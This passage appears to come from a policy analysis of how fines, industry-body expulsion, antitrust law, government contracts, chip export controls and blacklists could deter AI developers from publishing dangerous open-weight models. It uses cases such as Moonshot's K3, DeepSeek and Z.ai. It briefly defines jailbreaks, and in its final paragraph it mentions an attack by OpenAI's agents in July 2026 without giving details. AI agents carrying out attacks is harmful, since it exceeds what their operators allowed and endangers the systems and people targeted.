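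Liang has gone somewhat further at DeepSeek, telling investors that he would put research ahead of short-term profit and keep building open models, although some have pressed the company to find more ways to charge its users. Most outside investors had to accept a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, according to The Decoder. These terms leave Liang free to turn down money to keep the models open, though he may not do so.

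For someone with such convictions, B includes what Becker called psychic income, which a closed model does not provide. A delayed release would preserve much of it, since the public eventually gets the weights. A non-profit such as the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and code along with its weights, has little profit to weigh against a fine, but may care a great deal about the principle.

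A penalty can still affect a developer committed to openness if it threatens the developer's later work. If a laboratory that publishes one risky model would lose the chips or money it needs to build its next five, it has a good reason to hold that one back. A fine it could easily afford would not give it that reason.

### Where a moderate penalty could matter

A developer with a 50% chance of a $200 million penalty faces an expected penalty of $100 million, which is about 0.5% of the rise in Moonshot's valuation between the summer and October. Moonshot would still have published K3's weights unless doing so contributed almost nothing to that rise. DeepSeek is at least as hard to deter, given Liang's promises and his control of the company.

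The same threat could plausibly change what Meta or Alibaba does. Either company could easily pay $200 million, but each has recently judged that keeping its flagship model closed is better business, so the penalty might only have to change a close decision. Each could also publish a weaker model instead, as OpenAI and Google do while keeping their best models closed. If the penalty applied only to dangerous models, B would shrink to the extra benefit of publishing a dangerous model rather than a safer one. For Nvidia, which can sell chips to run either, that extra benefit is probably small.

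A small non-profit would very likely withhold its weights too, because a $200 million penalty could force it to close. But few such groups have the chips to train a model near the frontier.

A start-up that would not give up a release might still postpone it. Moonshot sold access to K3 for eleven days before it published the weights, with revenue rising fast, and could have continued for months. As long as a later release is still worth something, a start-up loses less by waiting six months than by never publishing, so a smaller penalty could make it wait. But if it expects a rival to publish a better model in the meantime, it will expect to lose nearly as much by waiting as by never publishing.

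## Expulsion from industry bodies and loss of government partnerships

Moonshot does not belong to the main American industry body for AI safety and sells nothing to the Pentagon, so neither could have punished it for publishing K3 by expelling it or canceling a contract. Google and OpenAI have much more to lose from such penalties. The threat of losing a membership or government partnership deters only a developer that has one, values it, and cannot easily replace it.

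### What the Frontier Model Forum could take away

The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a US non-profit founded in 2023. Its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members in June 2025. Of these, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published weights. But DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral and Nvidia were not members, so the Forum could not expel most of the leading open-weight developers.

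The main benefit of membership is information. Under an agreement all members signed in March 2025, they tell one another about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), about attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and about dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The sharing is voluntary and limited to members, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. An expelled company would stop receiving these warnings.

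That loss would probably matter little to the developers that a penalty for publishing weights most needs to deter. A warning about a jailbreak is less useful to a developer that has already published the weights, because it can only use the warning to improve the next version. Google and OpenAI would still miss the warnings, because they keep their best models closed, but some of the information becomes public anyway. The Forum's own examples include jailbreaks that Anthropic published and OpenAI's reports on misuse.

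The remaining members would also stop receiving warnings from the expelled company. If it had just published a dangerous model, they would have particular reason to want to know what it was building next. Cutting it off could also make that next model less safe.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, publish its guidelines for managing their risks, and have review processes that could delay or suspend a deployment. It must also support the Forum financially for at least three years. These criteria do not require members to keep their weights private, and they include no procedure for expelling a member. The Forum's bylaws may include one, as a trade association's usually do, but the Forum does not appear to have expelled anyone. Its board consists of members' representatives and its money comes from members' fees, according to its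 *Our mission*. If the board expelled a company for publishing weights, it would set a precedent that could later apply to most of the companies voting.

### Pledges with no membership to lose

A wider group of companies made commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Google, Mistral, Cohere, the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) among the 16 original signatories. All five have published weights, as has Meta, which also signed. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

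Some companies missed that deadline. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and neither Mistral nor Zhipu was among them. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February and promised a final version within three months. It published that version in August, the same month it released the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5. None of the three companies seems to have faced an official penalty for being late.

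Four major developers had made an earlier pledge at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, agreeing to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK's institute the promised access. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

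These pledges are hard to enforce by exclusion because a company gets most of the benefit, favourable publicity, on the day it signs. A government could remove the company from the list later, but that would also embarrass the government, which had presented the list as an achievement.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a newer pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. All except Anthropic have published weights. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the arrangement. None of these commitments limits the publication of weights. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

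President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Because the accord is so recent, there is little record of signatories breaking their promises.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might still act against a signatory that breaks a public commitment. But that would punish the broken promise, not the release. A company could complete every audit in the accord and then publish a dangerous model without breaking any promise. The threat of FTC action also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less or not sign at all.

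### A chemical industry programme without penalties

The American chemical industry has a longer record of an association setting standards without punishing members that ignore them. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies fell. The industry's US association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required every member to take part. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and dealing with their neighbours. During the 1990s the association did not require outside audits and had no real system for punishing members that fell short.

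King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using data on about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies. They took the emissions that plants have to report to the US government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Heavier polluters were more likely to take part in the programme, and members cleaned up more slowly than non-members.

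King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without meeting its requirements. Their evidence is limited because companies chose whether to belong to the association, and members may have differed from non-members in ways the emissions data could not show.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on nearly 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study the same year found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than half. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution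 mostly harms other people. Publishing dangerous weights is more like polluting, since other people would suffer most of the damage.

In the mid-2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. Certification shows that a company has procedures for controlling pollution, but not that it pollutes less. Researchers have studied this later period much less, and it is still unclear how much the audits reduced emissions.

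The evidence that penalties affect who joins is somewhat better. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* and found that some attracted heavy polluters more than others did. They concluded that explicit penalties were critical for keeping out companies that wanted to use a programme's reputation as cover. A credible threat of expulsion could do the same for an AI body, making membership a better sign that a developer is careful, but it would do nothing about developers that stayed out.

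### Why nuclear operators listened

American nuclear operators founded a much stronger body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. INPO sends experienced staff to inspect each plant roughly every two years and grades what they find. According to *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, INPO did not publish the grades, but its president presented them to a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the heads of badly run companies had to face their peers.

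Those peers had good reason to be annoyed, because another serious accident could have turned the public and Congress against every plant in the country, even the well-run ones. US law also makes all the operators contribute if the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance.

INPO could also rely on other organisations to give its judgments consequences. The industry's mutual insurer requires operators to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so an operator that left would have trouble insuring its reactors. As a backstop, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to close.

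The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure alone was not enough. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, according to Rees, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little about it. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company and the rest of the industry that senior management was to blame, and by the following spring the company's two top executives were leaving. INPO's criticism evidently carried more weight after the regulator's order.

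AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's vulnerability, because a disaster involving one company's model could bring strict regulation for them all. But nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by helping one another, while AI developers compete for the same customers and may gain from a rival's disgrace. A reactor's owner also always has something to lose, because it needs a licence and insurance for decades, whereas a developer can publish weights without either.

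OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body of their own, which they hope to launch by early 2027 and may call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided when Stan (2026) described the plan in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

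The AI companies' proposed body is based on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers. Federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion bars them from that business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA's work. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, Stan reports, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without a law that makes membership compulsory, a developer expelled from the new body could still publish its next model.

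An expelled developer could also look for another body to vouch for it. On the day K3's weights appeared, a different group of technology companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance (SiliconANGLE, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, argues from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. INPO's history supports this argument, even though INPO is one of the most admired examples of self-regulation.

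### When expulsion breaks antitrust law

An industry body that wanted to expel a member would have to consider whether the member could sue under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

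The leading case on expulsion is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops had formed a cooperative to buy stock in bulk. In 1978 it expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without explanation or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this was not illegal per se, because Pacific had not shown that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something shops needed to compete. Pacific had received about $10,000 in rebates in its last year as a member, and the Court found little other evidence in the record that expulsion had harmed it.

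Courts are most likely to allow expulsions that do the expelled company little harm, but these are also weak deterrents. The Frontier Model Forum could probably expel a member lawfully, because DeepSeek and Moonshot compete quite well without receiving its warnings. If a future body controlled something developers needed, such as a certificate that insurers and large customers required, the threat of expulsion would deter much more, but an expulsion would also be much easier to challenge in court.

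Good intentions may not protect an industry body from antitrust liability. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild said it was fighting piracy, but the Court objected to a private group making its own rules and punishing those who broke them. In 1978 the Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to protect public safety. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that even a compelling safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court regards as a plain restriction of output.

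A court might well see a pact against open weights that way, because several likely members sell access to closed models and lose customers to strong free ones. A body would be in a stronger legal position if it expelled companies for failing a published safety test, applied to both open and closed models, than if it expelled them just for publishing weights.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the large companies might use the combination to keep smaller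 rivals out.

The Justice Department has considered issuing guidance instead, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A possible model is a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies they could share technical information about cyber threats. Similar guidance would fit what the Frontier Model Forum already does, but it would be much less help to a group that wanted to control when its members release models. Guidance also does not prevent private lawsuits, so an expelled developer could still sue the group. The issue was still unresolved in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation needed an exemption at all.

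The Manhattan Institute instead proposes requiring companies that use the exemption to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. A company that refused to publish a safe model could then lose its legal protection. The scheme could also penalise companies for publishing a model that had failed its evaluation, and those that value the exemption would have a reason to follow both rules.

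### Testing agreements, contracts and bans on official use

A government does not need antitrust protection to end its own partnerships with companies. Of these, testing agreements involve the least money. In August 2024 the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. AISI also tests companies' models before release. The companies get free help from specialists, some of whom have non-public knowledge of weapons, and test results that customers may trust more than the companies' own.

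If a government ended such an agreement to punish a release, it would lose early access to the developer's next model. Early access is especially valuable for open-weight models, because testing can prevent a dangerous release only if it happens before the weights are published. After that, testers can download the model themselves. Ending the agreement would therefore punish the developer only mildly and leave the government less informed about the next release.

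Developers may also doubt that the benefit will last. CAISI's head resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The sooner a developer expects the relationship to end, the less the threat of losing it will deter them.

A company that loses a government contract loses only the profit from it. If a developer would keep half of a $200 million contract as profit, losing the contract costs it $100 million, and a 50% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $50 million. Like other moderate penalties, that might change a close decision at Meta but would not stop a fast-growing start-up, which is unlikely to have such a contract.

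Open weights also weaken this penalty because a government can use a published model without buying anything from the developer. A developer whose models are popular in government offices may therefore have no government contract to lose.

A government can ban its offices from using a developer's models. In early 2025 Taiwan, Australia and several US states, including Texas, barred DeepSeek from government devices or agencies. They were mainly worried that its app would send sensitive data to China, a concern that does not apply in the same way to weights running on a government's own computers. DeepSeek continued to publish its models, including V4 in April 2026.

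The government bans on DeepSeek are weak evidence about deterrence. Foreign agencies were never likely to be important customers for DeepSeek, and none of these governments offered to lift its ban if the company kept the weights of its next model private, so the bans gave it no reason to withhold them. A better test would be a developer that had valuable government business and could have kept it by not publishing weights.

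### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what the US military could do with Claude. The dispute did not concern published weights. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

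After the negotiations failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic in February 2026 of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ban reached well beyond the original contract, because a contractor might find it easier to stop using Claude altogether than to keep it out of its military projects. No reliable public total exists for the business Anthropic lost.

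Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the Pentagon had made them under separate legal powers. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government.

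On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a reprint of an ABC News story. The court delayed the effect of its ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

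Amodei refused to drop Anthropic's two restrictions when the Pentagon threatened the company, and the loss of business since then does not seem to have changed his mind. The contract was small relative to Anthropic's value. Anthropic also had a fair chance of winning in court, which made the expected penalty smaller. It might have lost the trust of staff and customers by giving in.

The threat of losing government business may still work on other companies. This case became public because the threat failed. A company that quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms to protect its contract would have left no lawsuit to study. A smaller developer that depended on military work would also have found it much harder to refuse.

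The dispute also suggests that governments sometimes carry out threats even when doing so hurts them. The Pentagon gave up a model it was already using and went to the trouble of removing it. If Judge Lin was right about the motive, it did so partly to influence other companies, and deterring others is the main reason to punish a release that nobody can undo. But the government did not cut Anthropic off completely. The appeals court's ruling did not bar the company from the rest of the federal government, and four days later Amodei signed the accord at the White House.

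The appeals court's reasoning would be harder to use against a developer that publishes weights. The court accepted that the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks. A developer cannot alter a copy that the Pentagon has downloaded and runs on its own machines. The Pentagon might still worry about a flaw hidden in the weights before it downloaded them, but that would be a reason to avoid the model whether or not the developer had also published it.

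## Cutting off chips, cloud computing and hosting

Moonshot sold nothing to the Pentagon, but it needs Nvidia's chips, and the US government has some control over who may buy or rent them. Moonshot also relies on sites such as Hugging Face to distribute its weights, and on cloud companies to run its models for customers who lack the hardware. Any of these suppliers could refuse to deal with a developer that publishes a dangerous model, and a government could order them to do so.

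A serious weakness of this penalty is that it comes after the weights are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a US order covering two closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. If Beijing had given Moonshot a similar order in August, Moonshot could have stopped selling access to K3, but people who had downloaded the weights could have kept using them. Taking away Moonshot's chips would not have stopped them either. It could only have delayed or weakened Moonshot's next model, so the threat deters a developer that cares more about its next model than about publishing its current one.

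### Who can stop a chip sale

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence, and since 2022 it has kept Nvidia's best chips from Chinese buyers. Its rules also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip can need an American licence even if it never passes through the US.

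Nvidia can also turn a customer away without waiting for the government. In June 2025 it put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce officials had asked for Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed the month before, but the government did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026. Nvidia is unlikely to refuse a customer for publishing weights, because open models help it sell chips. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for embracing Chinese AI rather than banning it.

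A ban on chip sales takes effect slowly because the chips a developer already owns will keep running for years. At first, the developer loses only the chance to add more. It can also look for substitutes. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for Nvidia's older H200 chip case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards that autumn, at a list price of over $35 billion, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*.

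Chinese developers can also buy from Huawei. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but the agency can do little about a Chinese company that uses them in China. These substitutes reduce the harm of a cut-off but don't eliminate it, because most are slower or scarcer than Nvidia's best chips.

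### Renting the chips instead

For several years, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* describes one such deal. An Indonesian telecoms company bought 32 racks of servers, holding about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for about $100 million, but only after it had found a customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. The newspaper found no evidence that the deal broke American law. BIS had advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer.

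Renting data centre capacity abroad to Chinese customers became a large business. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that big cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity on five- to seven-year contracts.

A data-centre owner can cut off a developer's computing power faster than a chip ban can. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice, and Parler took roughly a month to return with another host. A developer in the middle of training a model could save its progress and resume elsewhere, but it would have to find thousands of suitable chips in one place, which would probably take longer than finding ordinary web servers took Parler.

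However, the owner would lose a valuable customer. Moonshot agreed to pay about half the price of one Indonesian contract upfront, when 15% is typical, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). An owner has little reason to drop a customer like that for releasing model weights unless a government, lender or investor insists.

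### The Entity List and financial sanctions

The Entity List is the best-known American blacklist for technology. A seller needs a licence to send a listed company anything that US export rules cover, and officials usually presume that they will refuse it. A committee drawn from several departments can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted, or might act, against US national security or foreign policy. No court has to find that the company broke a law.

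That standard is probably broad enough to cover publishing a model that helps people make weapons. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS warned that it might list foreign companies that trained models for Chinese clients if the models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS has not announced a similar policy for publishing weights.

A listing does limited further harm to a Chinese AI developer, because the rules for China as a whole already keep it from getting the best chips. A listed developer would lose its chance of an H200 licence and its access to other American equipment and software. But the list restricts what people may send to a company, so Americans can still download its models or pay to use them.

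The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. That makes the list a poor tool for bargaining, because a developer that promised to keep its next model closed could not be sure that every department would agree to remove it.

The Treasury's financial sanctions are much harsher. When it puts a company on its main sanctions list, Americans must stop doing business with the company and freeze any of its property they hold, usually at once. Foreign banks tend to stop serving it too, because they need access to dollars. Sanctions would end Moonshot's revenue-sharing talks with American cloud companies and make its planned share sale in Hong Kong much harder.

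The Treasury can also use a milder measure that only stops Americans from investing. It did this to SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, in December 2021, just before the company was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale but completed it later that month, raising about $740 million with help from Chinese state-backed investors. A company with government backing can therefore raise money without American investors, at least for one share sale.

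### What happened to Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced K3, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of using a sophisticated internal system to distil American models, including Anthropic's Fable, on a large scale. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of these chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", Stan reported. The US bars sales of GB300s to Chinese companies.

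The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then threatened that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. He also noted that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned. Nobody had offered to drop the threat if Moonshot kept the weights private, so the release does not show that the threat was too weak to stop one.

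In August Moonshot signed contracts to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which the US also bars from sale to China, according to documents filed with Beijing regulators. The contracts valued each server at 13.5 million yuan, about four and a half times the American price, The Standard reported, citing Bloomberg. Together, the servers were valued at about 336 million yuan ($50 million) more than they would cost in the US. If the rent reflected that valuation, the difference is a rough measure of what export controls already cost Moonshot on one small cluster. It equals about 0.3% of the rise in Moonshot's valuation between the summer and October.

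In October, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro and charged a third less for it than for K3, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026). On 23 November, four months after Bessent threatened Moonshot, the US added seven companies to the Entity List, its first additions since October 2025. Moonshot was not among them. A new rule on data centres appears to have hurt Moonshot more than the threat did, although the rule was not aimed at Moonshot in particular.

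### The November rule on data centres

BIS published the rule on 19 November 2026. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. Earlier guidance, from 31 May, had confirmed that the chip rules also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains. That guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

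Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The same applies to Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure BIS uses that reflects how many calculations a chip can do and how precise they are.

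That threshold is very low for AI training. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 223 of the newer B300s, would exceed it. By the same figures, INF Tech's racks in Jakarta are at about seven times the threshold, yet The Wall Street Journal called that cluster small compared with the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that the most advanced models typically need. If Moonshot's 32 rented servers hold the usual eight chips each, they would exceed the threshold too.

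The rule also applies to chips already in place. A data centre needs permission to start using them to supply a Chinese company above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence, until about 17 February 2027. BIS also requires a separate licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies there. It has warned that it may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

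Moonshot reportedly reacted within days by walking away from a $150 million contract it had signed for B300 chips in Indonesia, which were due to start work as early as 2027. The Information reported this on 19 November, citing two unnamed people, and Moonshot has not publicly confirmed that the deal existed. If the report is right, losing the chips will affect models that Moonshot had yet to train, but not the release of K3, which by then had been publicly downloadable for almost four months.

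Moving the contract to Europe would not avoid the rule, which covers data centres anywhere outside the US. The rule does not cover data centres inside the US, because chips there have not been exported. Splitting the work among several small centres would not help much with training, because BIS adds together the computing power of centres that share a workload. Splitting might work better for serving customers, since each centre can run a separate copy of the model, though BIS could still treat the centres as linked.

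It is also unclear whether BIS has the power to enforce all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests BIS thought it needed the bill. Congress has not passed it. BIS now also claims that rentals in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's capacity have been illegal since 2023. The Carnegie Endowment had called such rentals perfectly legal six months earlier. A data-centre owner with a seven-year contract at stake would have good reason to challenge BIS in court.

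Even if the rule survives, it does little to deter publication because it applies equally to open and closed developers. Moonshot would face the same limits if it had kept K3 private. The rule might even encourage releases, since a company that cannot get enough chips to serve its customers has more reason to let other companies serve them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS also used the rule to remove an export control on model weights that it had already stopped enforcing.

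BIS could make the rule a better deterrent by changing how it grants licences. It reviews applications case by case, so it could in principle favour data centres whose Chinese tenants test their models and don't publish the dangerous ones. Developers would then have something to lose by publishing such models. BIS has shown no sign yet of planning this.

### Punishing the middlemen

Commerce listed seven companies on 23 November, including Megaspeed, several of its affiliates and a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

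Megaspeed's landlords responded quickly. DayOne, which rented 18 megawatts of data-centre capacity to a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia, began telling its lenders the next day that it would end the relationship within 90 days, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. DayOne hopes to sell shares in the US and would need to cut its links with Megaspeed to attract investors. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed in February, before any listing, because the US was investigating it.

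Experts disagree about how much the listing limits Megaspeed's access to chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, noticed that Commerce had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, he argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's ability to buy them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. On that reading, the listing matters because officials will refuse Megaspeed a licence by default. The reply is convincing for the most advanced chips, but weaker foreign-made chips may still get through.

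A middleman is easier to deter than the developer it serves. It gets little of the fame and few of the new customers that a release brings, and it depends on landlords and banks that avoid blacklisted companies. A government that wanted to punish the publication of weights could therefore threaten the companies that rent computers to the developer. But none of the listed companies knew of any rule against serving developers that publish, and Commerce acted against them over smuggling. For the threat to deter, a middleman would need to know in advance which releases would put it at risk.

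### DeepSeek and the cost of carrying out a threat

DeepSeek has been an obvious candidate for the Entity List. Clubic's *Affaire des puces NVIDIA* cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the Trump administration had put off listing DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

Washington had good reason to worry about retaliation. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. The two governments agreed to a truce that autumn, and a prominent new listing could have endangered it. A renewed trade war would hurt carmakers and arms companies with no stake in AI, and that harm could easily outweigh the benefit of punishing one developer.

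If the US will not list DeepSeek despite having other complaints against the company, other Chinese developers have little reason to expect to be listed for publishing weights alone. A postponed threat can still deter developers, but only if they believe that releasing weights would lead the government to carry it out.

American officials also disagreed with each other. Clubic reports that Bessent publicly criticised Commerce for being too slow ten days before it listed Megaspeed. BIS described its own data-centre rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule. As Stigler warned, a legal power deters little if the agency that holds it is reluctant to use it.

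### Z.ai after almost two years on the list

Z.ai is the longest-running test of a listing. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025 and accused it of helping to modernise China's military. The company said the decision had no factual basis.

The company kept publishing models, including GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It sold shares in Hong Kong, and its revenue grew fivefold in a year. American companies also used its models. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, when the model's developer had been on the American blacklist for 18 months.

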